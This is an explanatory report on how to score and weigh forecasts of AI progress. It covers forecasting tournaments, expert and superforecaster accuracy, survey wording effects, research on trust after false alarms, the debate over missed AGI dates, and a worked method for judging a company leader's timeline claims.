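For a yes-or-no question, organisers often use the Brier score. Suppose they had asked whether the best score would pass 50% that year. It didn't, so someone who said 70% would have scored (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and someone who said 30% would have scored 0.09. Forecasters do best under this rule by being honest. A person who really believes 70% can expect to score

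0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain. The rule thus removes the reason that Ottaviani and Sørensen found for shading a forecast towards the consensus, as long as forecasters care about their average score. If they care only about coming first, they still have a reason to exaggerate.

In May 2025, the Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey had written that he expected the FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. He admitted that he was wrong, saying he had relied too much on the benchmark's difficulty levels, although AI can sometimes guess an answer without properly solving the problem, and had read too much into o3's sudden jump. He could hardly have claimed that he meant something milder, because he had published both the number and the date.

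### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, began a contest in which five university groups forecast world events. Tetlock, whose experts had done poorly in his earlier study, helped to lead one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest's first two years. Volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose or leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012, and could change their probabilities until a question closed.

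The researchers randomly assigned some people to receive no training and others to take a course of about 45 minutes. The more effective version of the course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The researchers also assigned some people to work alone and others to discuss the questions in teams. In the second year, they put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

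The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts between a question's opening and its close. Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for both possible answers, so their scores are twice what they would be on the scale used elsewhere in this report. On their scale, always forecasting 50% scores 0.5.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
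|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The random assignment supports the conclusion that training and teamwork made people more accurate. The benefit of training was modest, and in the first week trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones.

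The superforecasters' results are harder to explain because the researchers selected them for accuracy and then gave them able teammates and a flattering title. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Luck can't explain much of their success, because they didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as lucky forecasters would have. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) likewise reports that skill was surprisingly consistent over time among 743 participants.

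Forecasters in every condition could see their own Brier scores, so the experiment had no comparison group without feedback and does not show that keeping score causes learning. Mellers and colleagues note that weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who also get clear and repeated feedback, are well calibrated too. That fits the idea that feedback helps, but both groups also have a lot of practice.

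In later years of the project, forecasters who had taken part before were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, although they had already seen their scores for at least one season. This suggests that people learn little from their scores unless someone also shows them how to improve. It isn't proof, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Without the scores, the researchers could not have known that a 45-minute course worked. The scores also showed that when people gave a probability of 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time, and many failed to revise the forecast as events changed.

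### What forecasters expected of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and tried to persuade one another. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants stopped changing their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

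By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition maths | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
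| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. By the method Redwood Research used for Amodei's prediction about code, they lead by between one and two bits on each. If the outcomes were independent, the leads would add up to about six bits, and someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now give the experts about 65 times as much weight. But all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that would have done badly on every question. The fair adjustment is therefore much smaller.

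Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The two groups did not underestimate progress in every technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. People who claim skill at predicting AI should therefore have to show that their forecasts are more accurate than extending the trend.

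The institute has since started LEAP, a three-year panel that repeatedly questions AI experts, superforecasters and the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and panel member, compared its forecasts and others with events in October 2026. The table combines results from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the AI Digest survey. Annualised revenue is the current rate of income projected over a full year.

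| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest median) | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest median) | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% (AI Digest median) | About 0.6% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (LEAP's median expert) | At least 33% |
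| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The median LEAP expert had not expected a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025. The figures may differ because the test's problems change over time.

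AI Digest's respondents predicted test scores fairly well but did worse on questions about the wider world. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

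### Whether almost everyone was too slow

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. By his account, company leaders were generally the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

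A forecast of six months for something that takes 18 is wrong by only 12 months, but it is off by a factor of three. Leaders' public remarks also often lack criteria for judging whether a prediction came true, as Amodei's did when he predicted that AI would write 90% of code. The evidence about leaders' predictions is therefore less reliable than the evidence from surveys in which everyone answered the same question.

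Todd's timing also makes forecasters seem more prone to underestimating than they were. He wrote in October 2026, and many of the forecasts he checked were for the end of that year. A forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as the actual figure passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' combined revenue, for example, might still be too high. The timing can't explain the tournament's results or the AI Digest revenue forecast, because those questions had already resolved.

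Forecast accuracy also depends on who answers the questions. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI Digest's respondents had already forecast 40% by the end of 2025, and they were almost exactly right. Most of them followed AI Digest online, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their enthusiasm suited a period of fast progress, and they might have done badly if progress had been slow.

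Todd describes two mistakes in his forecasting. He often assumed that progress would fall halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, but it stayed on the faster one. He also assumed that a figure that had risen from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when another doubling, to 20%, was the better guess. By his own assessment, his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, though few of the later ones have resolved. Readers can check his old numbers against the outcomes.

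### How a fixed question can still go wrong

What a question measures can change even when organisers fix its wording. AI Digest had also asked about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer. On OSWorld, a test of how well AI uses a computer, the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first reported an outcome of 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error. The test's maintainers had also altered most of its tasks in July, after people made their forecasts.

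People can also disagree about whether an event meets the criteria. The Good Judgment Project asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such confrontations had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the organisers counted this as a yes. A forecaster could have objected, because Mellers and colleagues describe the question as requiring at least one civilian death, and the victim was a coast guard officer.

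Trained teams scored 1.44 out of 2 on that question, about the same as someone who had said 15% throughout. Untrained people working alone scored slightly better (lower), at 1.31, so a good method can produce worse forecasts on any one question.

Prediction websites have similar problems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that Metaculus, a forecasting site, and the prediction markets cover few questions and that people can game their resolution criteria.

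Even when nobody changes the question, organisers can misreport the answers. LEAP asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described events. The institute at first presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. A share differs from a probability, just as expecting a candidate to get 55% of the vote differs from giving her a 55% chance of winning. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its announcement. It could do so openly because the original wording was still available.

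A large number of forecasts can also make the evidence seem greater than it is. In the AI Digest survey, respondents gave 906 valid 80% ranges, and about 77% of them contained the outcome, which is close to good calibration. But the ranges covered only seven questions. On company revenue, only 58% contained the outcome, because many people missed the same surge in sales. The overall percentage could have been very different in another year.

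Long-range questions are the hardest problem because few have resolved. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked specialists what the field should study, and the specialists ranked checking partly resolved forecasts among the highest priorities. In one approach to the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people's short-run accuracy was related to their views of humanity's long-term risks, and found no significant correlation. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 also did about as well as those who expected it later.

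The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming Bostrom as the judge makes it clear who decides the answer, but forecasters then have to predict his opinion as well as the technology.

### How the wording changes the answer

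AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016 about when machines will outperform people. The researchers' answers depend partly on how the question is worded. In one version, AI Impacts gives a probability and asks for a date, such as the year by which there is a 50% chance of human-level AI. In the other, it gives a date and asks for a probability, such as the chance of human-level AI within 20 years. Someone with consistent beliefs should give compatible answers to both.

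In practice, the two versions of the question get different answers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues tried both in a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and found that researchers gave 57% shorter timelines when they had to supply the date. For example, a 40-year timeline would shrink to about 17 years. The AI Impacts survey of 2016 had shown the same pattern. Sarma and colleagues put the typical effect of wording at 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition of AI. The median date in the AI Impacts surveys moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and a change of wording could have produced or hidden a shift of that size. AI Impacts can still detect a real change if it keeps the wording the same.

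A survey also needs to follow the same people to show whether they change their minds. When Zhang and colleagues compared separate groups of researchers from 2016 and 2019, the median predicted date moved only from 2058 to 2060. But among 49 people who answered the same version both times, it moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift could be due to chance.

They also describe a fair way to score forecasts that were almost right. Suppose a forecaster is confident that something will happen by 7 July, and it happens on 14 July. The forecaster gets a bad score despite being only a week out. A forecaster who spreads probabilities over many possible dates can get credit for coming close, under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand. The experts in Tetlock's interviews claimed that credit only after they knew the outcome.

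Todd reports that in December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an important unsolved maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, but mathematicians may take years to confirm it. If they do, the median will have been about 28 years too late. In answer to a LEAP question, Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027.

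On Metaculus, people can revise their forecasts at any time. The site shows the current community median beside a chart of earlier values, so a new forecast does not erase an old one. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts there for artificial general intelligence (AGI) have moved from about 50 years away to about five. In late July 2026 the site's medians were August 2028 for a weak form of AGI and October 2032 for a more demanding form. These shifts don't necessarily mean that individuals changed their minds, since new forecasters may have joined. As with the AI 2027 group's changing dates, a fair score has to cover the whole history of medians, not just the one that turned out best.

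Metaculus also holds seasonal contests. An AI won one for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Developers can test these systems on past events by giving them only the information available beforehand, then change the instructions and run the test again. Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore an ending they had read, even when he asked them to. An AI can avoid that problem only if its developers also kept the outcome out of its training data.

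## How audiences adjust their trust after missed predictions

Unlike tournament organisers, who score every forecast by a rule fixed in advance, most people who hear a prediction on the news keep no scores and decide for themselves how much to keep trusting someone who seems to have been wrong. Psychologists and economists have studied these decisions mainly with forecasts of natural hazards, especially weather, because people hear many weather warnings and soon learn whether each was right.

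### When an unlikely event happens

A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes look wrong, because unlikely events happen. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark) tested how people judge an expert after such an event. In the first of three experiments, 291 people read that a volcano was erupting and that an expert had estimated the chance of lava travelling 3.5 kilometres. Some read "unlikely", some "20% likelihood", and others both, in either order. All participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness from 1 to 5 before and after learning that the lava had gone beyond 3.5 kilometres.

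The expert lost credibility with every wording, but least with the number alone and most with "unlikely". The loss was significantly larger when the number followed "unlikely" in brackets than when it was given alone. Two more experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used stories about floods and forest fires. In these, the expert lost about as much credibility with a range such as 10–30% as with 20%.

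Some loss of trust is reasonable. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that an expert understands volcanoes, and thinks that if she doesn't, the lava is as likely to reach the mark as not. If she said 20% and the lava reached it, the listener's confidence in her should become

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.62.

If the expert said "unlikely" and the listener took that to mean 5%, the listener's trust in her should fall to 0.29. Jenkins and colleagues cite evidence that people do read "unlikely" this way, often using it for outcomes that have never occurred. The expert may therefore lose the listener's trust over a claim she didn't mean to make.

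This result helps technology forecasters less than it seems to, because most missed deadlines are the opposite error, where something the forecaster called likely does not happen. In an earlier study, Jenkins and colleagues found that the wording made no difference in that case. Giving a number may therefore protect only sceptics who called a breakthrough unlikely.

The ratings also didn't predict what people would do. After the flood or fire, participants were willing to pay more for home insurance, and the wording of the forecast had no clear effect on the size of the increase. The house was imaginary, so this is weak evidence about real decisions.

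### False alarms about ice and tornadoes

People may react differently to a long run of false alarms than to one surprise. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students decide each winter night whether to pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. In one version, the penalty was about six times the cost of salting, so a computer recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was above 17%. Over 60 nights it recommended salting 42 times, but the temperature reached freezing on only 17 of those nights. On average, students followed the advice for three nights before abandoning it.

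The advice they gave up was good, even though nearly 60% of the warnings were false alarms. Salting on all 42 nights would have cost $42,000, which is $60,000 less than the roughly $102,000 in penalties (17 × $6,000) from ignoring the advice.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment with 388 students that varied how often a computer gave false alarms about overnight freezing. Students made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, but also when they were very rare. Keeping them rare meant giving no warning on some risky nights. A slight reduction in false alarms made no clear difference. Students made better decisions and followed the advice more often when they were told the probability of freezing. In one of LeClerc's earlier experiments, students who began with a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust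 when the forecasts improved.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings. They estimated that when this share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more, other things being equal. Longer notice before a tornado reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms increased them, so they doubted that forecasters could save lives simply by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

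Areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that the statistics missed, and later research on how people respond to false alarms has given mixed results. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes James Spann, a weather forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false. He had "no doubt" that the false alarms killed people in 2011. Spann is familiar with his audience, but he can't know what they would have done after fewer false alarms.

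These findings apply only partly to claims about AI. People in Birmingham hear many warnings from the same service and can learn how often it is wrong. Few people will hear more than a handful of predictions with dates from any one AI forecaster, so they tend to judge "the experts" or "the industry" as a group, and one person's missed date can reduce trust in another. LeClerc's students also knew exactly what salting and freezing would cost, but nobody has comparable figures for advanced AI. The experiments do show that frequent errors can lead people to ignore a warning that is still worth heeding. Nobody has shown that stating a probability would prevent this for a ten-year forecast.

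### Imminent AGI "proven wrong"

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a large step towards AGI. That month David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", referring to people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, he said doomers had expected one model to improve itself suddenly and leave every rival behind, but the leading models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another. He added that models still needed people to prompt them and check their work, and that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". He thought competition would stop any one company from gaining too much control and would help America win the AI race.

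His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted both men in MIT Technology Review that December, in an article excerpted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

Sacks had some evidence against the idea that one company would pull far ahead, since none had done so by then. But AI 2027, the best-known forecast of imminent AGI, put its crucial events in 2027, so its date had not passed. A disappointing model two years before that date was a reason to expect slower progress and move the date back, but it didn't prove the forecast wrong.

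In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) made a more academic case of the same kind, testing AI 2027 and a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares against events from 2023 to 2025. He described both works as claiming that superintelligent AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Two or three years of events can show whether the early steps of such a scenario are happening, but they can't refute an outcome that may be eight years away. His description is also too strong for AI 2027, which has a "slowdown" ending.

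Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, and most said that their expected dates for AGI had moved slightly later in the past year. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". That is a fair description of an argument that would apply whenever AGI arrived, but a less fair defence of the whole movement, because some of its members put a year in a title and used it to urge governments to act quickly.

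### What a passed date can show

A missed date is evidence about whether an event will ever happen, but its strength depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that someone will eventually build AI that can escape human control and, if so, a 20% chance that it will happen by the end of 2027. If that year ends without such an AI, the reader's 80% should become

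(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.76.

Three misses in a row, each on a date the reader had given a 20% chance, would lower the reader's confidence from 80% to 67%. But if the reader had given arrival by 2027 a 90% chance, a single miss should lower that confidence from 80% to 29%. Krishnan's inference would therefore have been strong against people who were nearly certain of a date that had passed, but weak against those who had given it a modest chance.

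None of these figures measures how dangerous such an AI would be. A missed date is evidence about that danger only if the argument for danger also predicted some earlier harm that didn't appear.

Unlikely dangers can still justify precautions, as the road-salting experiment showed. A precaution that costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 20%. But anyone can justify any precaution by imagining a large enough loss, and precautions may not work. Sacks could therefore accept that the danger is real and still reasonably oppose a particular rule as too expensive.

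In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus rejects the early dates for AGI and argues that people who warned it was imminent gave AI companies free publicity. He also argues that their warnings may lead to "a boy-who-cried wolf situation" when AGI does arrive. He still wants much more work on AI safety because even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot".

Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who called the doomers' forecasts wrong "nearly without exception". The quoted passage doesn't list those forecasts, so readers can't check the claim. Marcus also quotes part of an essay he wrote in summer 2025 and wishes he had posted, in which he said that expecting all the weaknesses of language models to disappear within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That claim can still be tested, since the period ends in 2028. But unpublished drafts are a poor record of foresight, because writers have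 little reason to release the ones that turned out to be wrong.

### Right about benchmarks, wrong about everything else

Others have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same group's record. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions "frighteningly accurate". His success is a good reason to take his next forecast of AI's abilities seriously, but a weaker reason to believe his forecasts of how governments will behave.

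The political commentator Richard Hanania argues that predictions about AI's capabilities should be judged separately from predictions about its economic effects. He says people who predicted that AI would get much better very fast "have clearly been correct", but the economic growth and job losses that were supposed to follow are missing. Sam Altman graded his own company's predictions similarly.

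The evidence supports scoring forecasts of social effects separately, but not assuming that they are always exaggerated. AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue, which depends on customers as well as technology. Epoch AI found that they also underestimated the best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. Job losses depend on further decisions, such as whether employers reorganise work or ask the same staff to do more.

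A simple calculation shows why success on benchmarks proves little about jobs. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will be able to do a job by some date, a 50% chance that employers will adopt it if it can, and a 40% chance that they will cut most of their staff if they do. The chance of large job cuts is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16.

If a reader raises the first figure from 80% to 95% because of the forecaster's excellent record on benchmarks, the answer rises only to 19%. To raise it much further, the reader would need evidence about employers. For the same reason, a forecaster who was wrong about jobs may still be right about what the next model can do.

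### Weighing a new timeline claim

Suppose a newspaper reports in January 2027 that the head of an imaginary AI company expects AI to replace accountants by 2029. The reader should first find her original words. In the recording, she says that by the end of 2028 AI will prepare a company's yearly accounts without human help, and that accounting firms will have halved their staff. She has made one dated claim about capability and another about jobs, but she hasn't said that AI will replace all accountants. The reader should write down now what would make each claim true, for example that the accounts pass an ordinary audit.

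Next, the reader should list every prediction by the forecaster that has come due, using old interviews, letters to shareholders and saved web pages. Neither the forecaster's own list of successes nor a critic's list of failures is enough. For example, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists missed predictions for 2025 by Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, and its presenter doubts his own ability to foresee AGI if the people at the centre of the industry can't. But it wrongly puts the deadline for Amodei's prediction about code at the end of the year, when Amodei had set it for September.

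Suppose the search finds twelve claims, eight about capability and four about social effects. The capability claims have done better than the social ones, none of which has come true, even late.

| Capability claim | Months she predicted | Months it took | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| B | 18 | 18 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 18 | 1.5 |
| D | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| E | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| F | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
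| G | 24 | Not yet, after 60 | At least 2.5 |
| H | 12 | Not yet, after 36 | At least 3 |

A forecaster met two of her eight deadlines for capability and none of her four for jobs. Small samples give extreme percentages, so a common correction adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each record. That gives her new capability claim a 30% chance of coming true on time (3/10) and her new jobs claim a 17% chance (1/6). Scoring all twelve predictions together would give both claims 21%, which is too low for the capability claim and too high for the jobs claim.

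The table also gives her usual delay. The median ratio is 2, so the best guess is that AI able to prepare the accounts will take four years instead of two, arriving at the end of 2030. It could come on time, or later than 2032. Leaving out claims G and H because they are unfinished would lower the median to 1.75 and make her look more punctual than she is. If a speaker has no record, a rough substitute is Todd's estimate that what company leaders predict within six months takes six to 18 months. The reader has no basis for dating the job cuts, because none of her earlier social predictions has happened.

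Finally, the reader should allow for missing records. Suppose two years of her interviews have disappeared and probably contained four more capability claims. She met 2 of 12 deadlines (17%) if she missed all four, and 6 of 12 (50%) if she met them all. The 30% estimate should therefore become a range from 17% to 50%. As the filter formula implies, finding more claims from other years won't show what she predicted in the lost interviews. The lower end is more likely if she deleted the interviews herself, but there is less reason to favor either end if the website that hosted them closed.

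This range describes only her record, so good direct evidence about the technology should outweigh it. If AI is already preparing accounts for small companies in 2027, for example, her past delays matter less. An accounting firm also needs to compare the cost of preparing with the cost of being caught unprepared. If preparing costs a fifth as much, a 30% chance is reason enough to start now, even though she will probably miss her date again.
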